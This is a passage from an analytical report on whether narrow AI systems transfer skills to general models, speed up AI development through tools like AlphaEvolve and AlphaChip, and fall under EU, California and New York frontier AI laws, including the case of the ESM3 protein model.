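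The two kinds of practice worked about equally well for Qwen3-4B-Base, whose average over 13 tests rose from 45.5 to 60.6 with games and to 60.8 without them. For Mistral-Nemo, a model from another developer, games lowered the average slightly, from 43.1 to 42.7, while the other problems raised it to 53.7. Self-play after this stage added between 0.2 and 1.9 points across four models. This isn't an exact replication of SPIRAL, whose models had no teacher, and the teacher here may already have passed on much of what self-play would have taught. Still, the results suggest that a model can get most of the benefit from almost any kind of careful reasoning practice.

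Training on games worked better when there were more of them. Li and colleagues had a language model invent 26 new games, checked the games automatically, and reached an average score of 62.5 by training on the enlarged collection. With the amount of training data held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. Variety seems to help transfer, whereas each AlphaZero network practised a single game millions of times.

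*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to passing on the kind of knowledge AlphaZero has. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the results of game searches, which ranked possible moves and showed their consequences. The model's win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. However, the model chose a legal move in only about 75% of the positions tested, and the researchers found that transfer depended on the model and its settings.

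Winning a game doesn't always require reasoning that is useful elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) criticises self-play that rewards only the result, because a trick that works in one game gets the same reward as a general method. Showing a model a solved game isn't much help either. In *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), adding one to the prompt lowered accuracy on real-world visual reasoning by 1.34 points on average, though the effect varied between models and tasks.

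### Where transfer stops

Transfer can fail even between versions of the same task. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to run small string functions backwards. For example, if a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 2041 could come from 2041, 7596 or several other inputs, and the model has to find two of them. Working backwards one digit at a time is a better method than guessing whole strings and checking them.

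After RL, the model solved about 90% of problems like those in its training, even when the functions were new, and it used the good method 85% of the time. It still scored above 80% when it had to find more solutions. When the input and output differed in length, its accuracy fell to 6%, mostly because it went back to guessing until it ran out of space. Training it at the same time on functions with only one solution, where working backwards is easier, restored much of the lost accuracy. The model evidently had a general method but didn't use it when the problems looked unfamiliar.

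*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar limit on transfer between subjects. Training on logic problems raised a model's score on a logic test to about 97%, while training on other subjects mostly left it at around 30%. The researchers suspect that pre-training includes too little logic material, so the model needs direct practice.

Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, seem to need a different kind of reward. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training with an automatic verifier improves open-ended answers only up to a point, whatever prompts the developers use. Transfer in the other direction works better. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second network judging the answers, improved performance in mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. If this holds for larger models, developers may not need to train a model on a narrow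 domain even to improve its mathematics.

### Why this doesn't make AlphaZero general

Every model in these experiments could read, write and answer questions on many subjects before the special training. A Qwen model that learned in poker to consider each case separately could do the same with an equation, because it expressed both in words. Neither AlphaZero's chess network nor AlphaFold uses words, so nobody can ask either one to solve an equation, even if it has learned something like case analysis.

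The results of Ren and colleagues support this explanation. They gave several models worked solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 14.7% to 41.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and gained 6 to 9 points in programming and science. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but started out weaker, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% on the AIME and gained 4 to 5 points in programming and science, while its instruction-following score fell by more than 11 points. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models tended to imitate the length of the solutions without the reasoning in them. A model apparently needs considerable general ability before solutions to a narrow game can add to it.

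Transfer also did not require superhuman play. The SPIRAL model won only 54% of its games of noughts and crosses and 33% of its negotiations against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and fairly cheap general model. Its mathematics improved even though it had no lead in these games. Training it to become the world's best Kuhn poker player might not have improved its mathematics any further.

Narrow systems can still supply training data for general models. In the Snake experiment, Xie and colleagues took the training positions from a small network they had trained only to play Snake. This is a modest form of spillover, since the network only had to produce a good variety of positions.

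It is also unclear how far these results apply to the general frontier. Most of the models have between 4 and 20 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. A method that adds ten points to a small model may add nothing to one that already reasons well. SPIRAL's most advanced model gained only a little, which is some evidence for this.

### General models caught up in mathematics

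Specialized systems led at the International Mathematical Olympiad for a year. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and Gemini Deep Think and a general-purpose OpenAI model reached gold in 2025 with proofs written in ordinary language.

General models have improved quickly on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems compiled by Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 97.6% in September 2026.

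These two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. But the errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would mean solving less than 9% of the others.

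General models have also moved beyond tests. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI run that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean. The Lean proofs are easier to trust than the rest, which mathematicians still have to check. Lean is still useful here, but for checking a general model's proofs rather than as the environment in which a specialised prover works.

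### Chess, Go and proteins are different

To look ahead in chess, a language model has to predict exactly where every piece will be. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes a test in which models were given a disguised version of a game's rules and had to work out the state of the game after five moves. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions overlapped closely with the true position, at 0.915 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 10% were completely correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 25% completely right, and Llama 3.3 70B got none.

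If the risk of a mistake is the same on every move, a 10% success rate after five moves implies a success rate of about 63% per move and 1% after ten moves. Stockfish doesn't have this problem, because ordinary code updates the board for it. The test shows why playing from text alone is hard, but it doesn't measure how well the models play or how far the models of late 2026 are behind Stockfish. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and disguising the rules took away much of the benefit of having read about chess.

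Even a little specialised training can be enough for a model to beat general models at a simple game. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on Snake won eight of ten games against both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading general models when they came out. It also won six of ten against o4-mini, but that could easily be luck over so few games. The training carried over to some Atari games the model had not been trained on. Its score doubled in Ms. Pacman, but fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout.

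The lead in protein structure prediction has apparently passed from one specialist system to another, since AlphaFold 3's main challengers, IsoDDE and ESMFold2, both specialise in molecules.

This difference is probably due in part to what a model can learn from text. Textbooks and papers explain how to do mathematics, and programs can check many answers quickly, so a developer can pre-train a model on the explanations and then improve it with RL. Predicting a protein's shape relies on patterns across millions of sequences, which people don't describe in prose, and checking a new prediction in a laboratory can take months.

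Checking results with little compute isn't enough by itself, because checking takes just as little compute in chess and Go. In those games, specialists gain a lot from fast, precise search. Stockfish searches millions of positions a second, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning needs many words for each position. Developers' priorities may also matter. A company has good commercial reasons to improve its general model's mathematics, but few to teach it chess when Stockfish is free. It is hard to say how much each factor contributes with only a handful of domains to compare.

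### Calling a specialist

A general model doesn't have to learn a specialist system's skill if it can run that system. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software to carry out a task, could take a protein sequence from a user's question, send it to AlphaFold, and receive the predicted coordinates and confidence scores. It would predict structures exactly as well as AlphaFold from the first attempt. Similarly, an agent could run Stockfish to get around its trouble with chess positions.

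Using a tool doesn't change the agent's own parameters, so the agent loses the skill when it loses access to the tool. It also needs some judgement to use the tool well. An agent that ignored AlphaFold's low confidence scores could design an experiment around a structure that doesn't exist.

In AlphaProof Nexus (2026), Gemini solved the same nine Erdős problems with or without AlphaProof as a tool. AlphaProof added little because Gemini had become good at the same work. AlphaFold would probably add much more, because a language model doesn't learn to predict protein structures by reading about proteins.

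Whether tool use advances the general frontier depends on what counts as the system. Morris and colleagues classify systems by what they can do, so an agent with AlphaFold counts as more capable than the same agent without it. But the improvement covers only one domain, and any other agent with access to AlphaFold gets it too. A publicly available specialist system therefore makes all general agents a little more capable without changing which of them leads. A private one could give its owner's agent an advantage, but only on tasks in its domain.

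## Can a specialised system speed up AI development itself?

A specialised system can speed up AI development by improving the chips, data centres or software that AI companies use. The published gains are small so far, and nearly all the figures come from Google, which offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Training Gemini involves multiplying large matrices. A chip can't hold a whole matrix in its fastest memory, so a small program called a kernel cuts the matrices into tiles and multiplies them piece by piece. The best tile size depends on the chip and on the shape of the matrices. Engineers either handwrite rules for choosing the tile size or have a program search for the best one for every new shape.

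AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for dividing matrix multiplications into tiles. It timed each candidate rule on real TPUs, using half of a collection of matrix shapes from Google's work, and the developers kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes. Google DeepMind reports that the matrix multiplication kernel became 23% faster on average and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The rule changes only the tiles, not the mathematics, so this gain doesn't come from AlphaEvolve's better-known method for multiplying 4×4 matrices.

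AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time, cutting several months of work to days according to the technical paper, or weeks to days according to Google DeepMind's announcement.

A second result concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take new jobs, even if most of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

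score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the same for memory. The last two terms raise the score when the two shares are similar. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.1 and 0.8, and the score is about −9. Other things being equal, Borg picks the first machine. The job would have left the second with 18 free cores but only 2 gigabytes of free memory, a combination few jobs could use.

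After introducing the formula everywhere, Google found that it recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources. This measurement is better evidence than a simulation, but it covers all of Google's computing, not just AI. The developers preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, the approach behind AlphaGo, partly because engineers can read and debug a formula.

The other two results from 2025 probably did less for training. AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5%, but for a model that was already trained and running on GPUs. This would reduce the GPU time needed to produce answers, but not shorten training. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, though Google DeepMind acknowledges that design software used later in the process independently found the same improvement.

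In May 2026 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure and a regular tool in TPU design. The system had taken two days instead of months to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said that Google had built one of AlphaEvolve's "counterintuitive" circuit designs into the next generation of TPUs. The update gave no new figure for training time, however. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), which presented the system to customers five months earlier, had repeated the original figures of 23%, 1% and 0.7%. The effect on Gemini's training may have grown since 2025, but Google's figures don't show an increase.

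### What a 1% saving is worth

The two figures for the Gemini kernel imply a limit on how much it could ever save. If the kernel takes a fraction f of the training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

so f is about 5%. (If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, f is about 4%.) Even if the kernel took no time at all, training would be only about 5% shorter. The 1% is a rounded number, so the true limit could be a few points higher or lower.

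Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year, or 0.44% a day. We can use this to convert savings into days of growth:

| Reduction in training time | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|
| 1%, as reported | 2.3 days |
| 5%, if the kernel took no time | 12 days |
| Ten separate savings of 1% | 23 days |
| 69 separate savings of 1%, which halve the time | 157 days |

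A saving of 1% therefore lets Google train a given model about two days earlier. This is a one-off gain that doesn't change the growth rate afterwards. Some of it may already be included in the growth that Epoch AI measures, because faster kernels let a chip do more useful operations per second.

Many small gains could add up. If Google found 69 savings of 1% every year, the computation it could effectively put into training would grow tenfold a year instead of fivefold. Software gains on this scale are possible, at least for running models. In an interview reported by 张 in *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, Amin Vahdat, Google's head of AI infrastructure, said that the company has to double its capacity to serve AI models about every six months, and that software probably contributes at least as much as hardware. At that rate, capacity grows fourfold a year. If software and hardware contribute equally, software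 alone doubles capacity each year, which is equivalent to about 70 gains of 1%. But Vahdat was talking about all of Google's software and model improvements, and AlphaEvolve's share could be small.

Such savings are probably harder to find in code that experts have already tuned. Google DeepMind reports that Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's.

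The gains could also reinforce one another, since faster training could lead to a better Gemini, which could in turn improve AlphaEvolve. The developers also suggest training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds. In 2025 they called the gains "moderate" and said each round of this feedback took months.

### AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip

Before AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind had built narrow models for similar work. AlphaTensor's improved method for 4×4 matrices (2022) works only in binary arithmetic, so it can't speed up Gemini's training. AlphaDev (2023) found faster routines for sorting short lists, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them. Sorting accounts for little of a language model's training time, so AlphaDev probably had a negligible effect on AI development.

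AlphaChip is more relevant because Google uses it to design the chips that train Gemini. According to Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a chip consists of dozens of blocks, each containing large components, such as memory, and many small logic gates. Engineers have to arrange these so that the wires are short and don't get too crowded. AlphaChip places the large components on a grid one at a time, and a conventional program then arranges the small ones. Like a Go program, AlphaChip receives its reward only at the end, when the layout is complete. It first practises on other blocks, which is called pre-training.

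*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in another and 25 in a third, Trillium. It calls the layouts superhuman. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that AlphaChip has shortened the design process and made the chips faster. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that in the first of these generations, the wires in AlphaChip's blocks were 3.2% shorter than in human layouts. This doesn't mean the chip was 3.2% faster. Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* notes that people still did most of the design work.

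### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared it with human experts, a commercial design tool and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it, and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse to avoid getting stuck. In the first version of their study, the human experts and simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip.

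Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, replied that this test was unfair, comparing it to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They said Cheng and colleagues had left out the pre-training, used one-twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technology.

The objections were reasonable, and Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study with most of them in mind. They used Google's own pre-trained model, doubled the length of training, gathered experience with about ten times as many processes as before (still half of Google's number), and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. These are their main results for the pre-trained AlphaChip on nine combinations of design and technology:

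| Measure | Simulated annealing better | AlphaChip better |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the wires in the finished layout | 7 | 2 |
| The score that AlphaChip learns to optimize | 6 | 3 |
| Total delay beyond the time allowed | 3 | 6 |

AlphaChip did better on timing, which matters a great deal in a chip, but needed much more computation. On one processor design it used about 21,500 CPU-hours, compared with about 900 for simulated annealing, if one GPU counts as ten CPUs. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six tests on large designs.

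Goldie and colleagues also objected to the comparison with the commercial tool, because the version tested came out years after AlphaChip and might have copied it. To check this, Cheng and colleagues ran the tool's 2019 version, which is older than the AlphaChip paper, on one design. The tool's layout had wires about 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but AlphaChip's layout did better on timing.

The two sides still disagree about pre-training. Goldie and colleagues report that on a processor called Ariane, AlphaChip without pre-training needed 48 hours to come close to the results it reached in six hours with pre-training. Cheng and colleagues found little difference in speed on their versions of Ariane, but on a design four times as large, AlphaChip worked only with pre-training.

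Igor Markov, a chip designer at the software company Synopsys, went further and accused AlphaChip's developers of questionable research practices. They deny this and report that *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated and found little to correct. Like the developers, both critics have a stake in the dispute, since Synopsys sells competing tools and Kahng helped develop one of the methods that the developers claimed AlphaChip beat.

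Cheng and colleagues have the stronger evidence on public designs, because they published their data and scripts. They knew of no successful independent reproduction of Google's results as of November 2025. But they couldn't test AlphaChip on the TPU blocks where Google uses it. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip beat two leading commercial tools on Google's own blocks in 2020, by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, with a few ties in each comparison. The tools' licences prevent them from publishing the details. They also argue that Google would not put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar chip project to support a research paper. That is a good reason to think the layouts are at least adequate, but other software might have done just as well.

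AlphaChip's effect on AI development depends on how much worse Google's chips would be without it, and nobody has published an estimate. AlphaChip is unlikely to explain much of the chips' overall progress. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) reports that Google's latest training chip is about 2.8 times as powerful as its predecessor, and mentions other changes, including more memory, faster storage access and a redesigned architecture.

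### General coding agents do more of the work

General-purpose models now do much more of the engineering at AI companies than specialised systems such as AlphaChip do. In April 2026 Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved this code, according to TradingPedia's *Alphabet Shares Rise as Google Cloud Expands AI Chips* (2026). Anthropic also reported in 2026 that its general-purpose models did a large share of its engineering.

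AlphaEvolve needs a task whose result can be scored, whereas a coding agent can also fix a bug, write a test or build a tool for researchers when nobody can express the result as a single score. AlphaEvolve's language models and evolutionary search both seem to matter on tasks that can be scored. It did worse at finding methods for matrix multiplication when its developers replaced its mixture of Gemini models with a single small one, or removed the evolutionary search. As coding agents improve, they may be able to tune kernels without AlphaEvolve's special software, much as Gemini became able to work on the Erdős problems without AlphaProof.

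The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster AI development has become. If programming took 40% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI made programming four times as fast, the whole project would take 70% as long as before, making it about 1.4 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would be less than 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and interpret the results.

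In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. A smaller speed-up is still possible, and Anthropic was assessing its own work. But if general agents that do a large share of a company's engineering haven't clearly doubled its progress, a 1% saving from AlphaEvolve can't have changed Google's much.

### What the system works on matters more than its breadth

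Improving AlphaChip, which arranges components on computer chips, could give Google better chips for training Gemini. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is about as narrow, but improving it would not make any language model faster to train.

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve also reduced errors by 30% in a program that corrects DNA sequences and shortened a logistics company's delivery routes by about 10%. These percentages are much larger than the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, but neither improvement speeds up AI development.

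A broader system can work on more of the obstacles to faster progress. A kernel can account for only about 5% of Gemini's training time, so a system that could only tune that kernel would soon run out of things to improve, whereas a general coding agent can move on to the next problem. But a narrow system could still have a large effect if it improved a big enough part of the process. One that only designed chips, but doubled their speed, would do far more for the general frontier than the AlphaEvolve results Google has published so far.

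## Do frontier AI laws cover narrow systems, including dangerous ones?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York mostly leave narrow systems out. They apply to models that can do many different tasks, so a Go program or AlphaFold falls outside them no matter how good it is. For the same reason, they leave out protein-design models that some biosecurity researchers consider a possible danger.

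The three laws mainly require developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess risks, publish information and report serious incidents. EU law also requires them to reduce the risks they find. None of the laws forbids companies from advancing the frontier, but anyone drafting a stricter rule would probably start from the definitions in these laws.

### The European Union's two thresholds

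The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't specify how many tasks are enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

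- Its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.
- It can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes that much compute. This is about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The Commission included models that generate language because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It included image and video generators because their output is flexible, though it acknowledges that they usually have fewer uses.

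A model that meets both conditions of the test is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually broad model can qualify without meeting them. The Commission gives examples of specialised models that are out of scope despite being trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. They include models that only transcribe speech, even though these produce text, as well as models that only play chess or video games and models that only simulate the weather or other physical systems.

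The Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is close to the UK government's 2023 definition of frontier AI. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest this by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to the safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

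Designation applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised model cannot enter the stricter category even if it is highly capable and hazardous.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce the duties with fines from August 2026, while developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

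### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model in two steps. First, it must be a "foundation model", which has to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on a broad data set.
- Its developer designed it for generality of output.
- It is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

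Second, its training must have taken more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU's higher threshold. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, the same three conditions and the same threshold. The original version, which the governor signed in December 2025, did not have those conditions. The law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), says it covered any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from one (trained to reproduce its behaviour). A Go program whose training exceeded both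 amounts would have been a frontier model under that definition.

New York's lawmakers may not have intended to exempt narrow systems. Cooley describes most of the amendments as an effort to match California's law. The amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The narrower definition made little practical difference at the time, since AlphaGo Zero and the other narrow models discussed here used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

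California's definition of "catastrophic risk" has the same limit. It includes expert-level help with a biological weapon only when the help comes from a frontier model, so the same help from a specialised protein model wouldn't count. Harm from a frontier model combined with other software does count if the frontier model materially contributed to it, so the definition could cover harm from a general-purpose agent that uses the protein model as a tool.

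The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem. It wrote in the law's opening findings that foundation models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that additional legislation may then be needed. But this concerns smaller general models rather than narrow systems. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year to keep "frontier model" focused on foundation models at the frontier, so these reviews are unlikely to add narrow systems.

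### Five systems under these definitions

AlphaGo Zero used around 3 × 10^23 FLOP if self-play counts as training. AlphaFold 2 trained for eleven days on 128 TPU cores, each capable of roughly 6 × 10^13 operations a second, so it used at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. The actual figure is lower because real training runs never sustain full speed.

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale that represent a protein's sequence, structure and function together. A user supplies what they know, such as part of a sequence and some keywords about function, and the model fills in the rest, so it can design new proteins as well as predict the shapes of existing ones. The versions have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and anyone can download the smallest.

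Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version. This is probably a mistake. They also report 771 billion tokens of training data, and the usual shortcut of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The same calculation for the largest version gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is much closer to the published figure and could match it if the model was trained on the data more than twice. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, also attributes about 10^24 FLOP to the largest version. If the published figure is for that version, the downloadable model, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, is well below the EU's lower threshold instead of ten times above it.

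| System | Training compute (FLOP) | EU: general-purpose model? | California and New York: frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | About 3 × 10^23 | No: it only plays Go and generates no language or images | No: its output isn't general, and its compute is over 300 times too low |
| AlphaFold 2 | At most 7 × 10^21 | No: it is below 10^23 and generates no language or images | No: its output isn't general, and its compute is over 10,000 times too low |
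| AlphaProof (2024) | No reliable figure | Probably not: it generates text, but only for one narrow task | No: it outputs only Lean proofs |
| AlphaEvolve | No model of its own; Google doesn't publish Gemini's figure | Gemini is; AlphaEvolve is a system built on it | Gemini is, if its training took more than 10^26 |
| ESM3, largest version | About 10^24 | Probably not: it generates proteins, not human language | No: its compute is about 100 times too low |
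| ESM3, downloadable version | About 6.5 × 10^21 | Probably not: it also falls below 10^23 | No: its compute is over 10,000 times too low |

AlphaProof is harder to classify under EU law than under the American state laws. The European Commission treats computer code as text, so Lean proofs count as language. AlphaProof would therefore meet both conditions of the simple test if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Only the exception for narrow models would then exclude it, as with the speech transcriber.

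The Commission regards everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If Google trained Gemini further until it was good only at Lean, the result would apparently still count as Gemini and carry the same duties. This doesn't apply to AlphaGeometry 2's language model, because Google DeepMind trained it from scratch on geometry. A company that specialised another developer's model would take on duties only if it used more than a third of the original training compute.

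The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* calls for a clear distinction between general-purpose models and AI systems, and *Recital 100* addresses systems that contain such a model. For AlphaEvolve, the duties discussed here apply to Gemini, regardless of the software Google builds around it. A much better evolutionary search would make AlphaEvolve more capable without changing its legal status or Gemini's.

These definitions also leave out a model's effect on later models, because they classify it by its breadth and training compute. A much better AlphaChip could speed up progress in general AI, but all three laws would still exclude it because it only arranges chip components.

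### Hazardous without being general

Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the EU has left out the models that could cause the worst biological harm. A chatbot might enable more people to attempt an attack by explaining things they would otherwise need training to understand. A biological AI model, which is trained mainly on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, might instead make an attack or a laboratory accident more severe. The concern is as much about what such models may be able to do in future as about what they can do today.

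The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the EU's rules. The Act's code of practice lists biological attacks and accidents among the systemic risks. The Act itself gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider when it designates a model. But a model that works only with such sequences is unlikely to count as general-purpose, so the Commission will probably never consider it for designation.

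To assess whether ESM3 should be regulated, Qureshi and colleagues compared its documented abilities with a seven-step model of how a biological attack could happen. They judged that ESM3 could plausibly make four steps easier. They also cited earlier mathematical work showing that help with several steps can matter even if no single step becomes easy.

As a simplified example, suppose that an attacker must succeed at all seven steps and has a 50% chance at each. The overall chance is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. Raising four of the chances to 60% doubles the total to about 1.6%. But if one of the other steps has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, the same improvements raise the total from about 0.0016% to 0.0032%. How much the doubling matters in practice therefore depends on how hard the remaining steps are, including those that software doesn't help with.

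Qureshi and colleagues don't have good evidence about those remaining steps. They worked from ESM3's documentation, used their own judgement to rate each step, and did no experiments. They acknowledge that their model combines major practical barriers, including materials, laboratory access and the risk of detection, into a single step.

Other researchers disagree about the size of the danger. Qureshi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Peppin and others, who consider today's biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk. They also cite works, including a 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, that argue AI tools are highly likely to make chemical or biological weapons significantly easier to develop. That claim covers AI tools in general, so it isn't direct evidence about specialised protein models.

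The case for calling ESM3 dangerous is therefore weak, but the objection to the definitions doesn't depend on it. Even if careful tests showed that a future protein model was clearly hazardous, the model would still not be general-purpose, and the Commission would have no obvious way to impose the stricter duties.

### Could the EU's wording stretch to proteins?

Hopkins proposes two ways to bring the most capable biological models under the Act without amending it. One is to treat protein and DNA sequences as language. The guidelines refer to models that "generate language" without specifying human language, and ESM3 processes its sequences as tokens much as a chatbot processes words.

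This interpretation seems strained. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that this points to human language. Chess games also have a written notation that a model can learn token by token. If any such notation counted as language, the Commission could not have cited a lack of language as a reason to exclude a chess model.

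Hopkins's other proposal relies on the exception for unusually broad models. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, and label a protein's function. It does all this with little or no retraining, so it is clearly broader than AlphaFold 2. She also notes that one biological model's output can be another's input, so a combination of models has more uses than any one alone. The Commission accepts image generators as general-purpose although they only make pictures, so it could reasonably accept a model that performs many tasks with proteins.

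On the other hand, the Commission excludes a model that generates music from written prompts, even though the variety of possible songs is enormous. It also excludes models of physical systems, which arguably resemble ESM3 more than an image generator does. The Act doesn't specify whether breadth within one field is enough. The Commission could decide either way, so this is a better route than redefining language. But developers couldn't predict the result with much confidence.

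Even if ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, its developer's basic duties would mostly concern documentation and copyright. The largest version of ESM3 used only about a tenth of the compute that triggers a presumption of systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate it as a model with systemic risk to require its developer to test for biological risks. To do that, the Commission would have to argue that a specialized protein model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general models. That argument is much easier to defend for impact than for capabilities.

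### The burden on ordinary science

Biologists use these models to design vaccines and treatments, and wider rules would affect many projects that pose no danger. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the Act exempts models built purely for research. But that exemption is narrow, and she says it does not cover the largest version of ESM3 because that version also has commercial uses.

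A well-funded university research group could afford to train a model that reaches the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations. A modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 70,000 hours, which would cost roughly 140,000 dollars at two dollars an hour. The European Commission seems to have worried that academic models would reach the threshold. It raised the threshold above the value in its public consultation because several models below 10^23 FLOP had come from non-commercial research groups.

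The basic duties, such as having a copyright policy and summarizing the training data, would also do little to prevent the misuse of protein models. Most of the biosecurity benefit would come from the stricter duties, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. It therefore makes sense to apply the stricter duties to a few models that give real cause for concern, instead of applying the basic ones to every large biological model.

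The conflict is harder to resolve when developers release a model openly. Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as a typical safeguard, and ESM3's larger versions are available only through an online service with safety filters. A developer can't restrict access after publishing a model's parameters, because anyone may already have a copy. But open release also let so many biologists use AlphaFold and its successors. A rule that led developers to withhold such models would harm science, so lawmakers should have fairly strong evidence of danger before adopting one.

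New York instead exempts accredited universities in the state engaged in academic research. This protects science but doesn't match the risk very well, since a model is equally hazardous whether a university or a company releases it.

### Ways to cover biological models

Qureshi and colleagues set out four remedies for the EU, and more than one could be adopted together:

- **Designation:** The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act.
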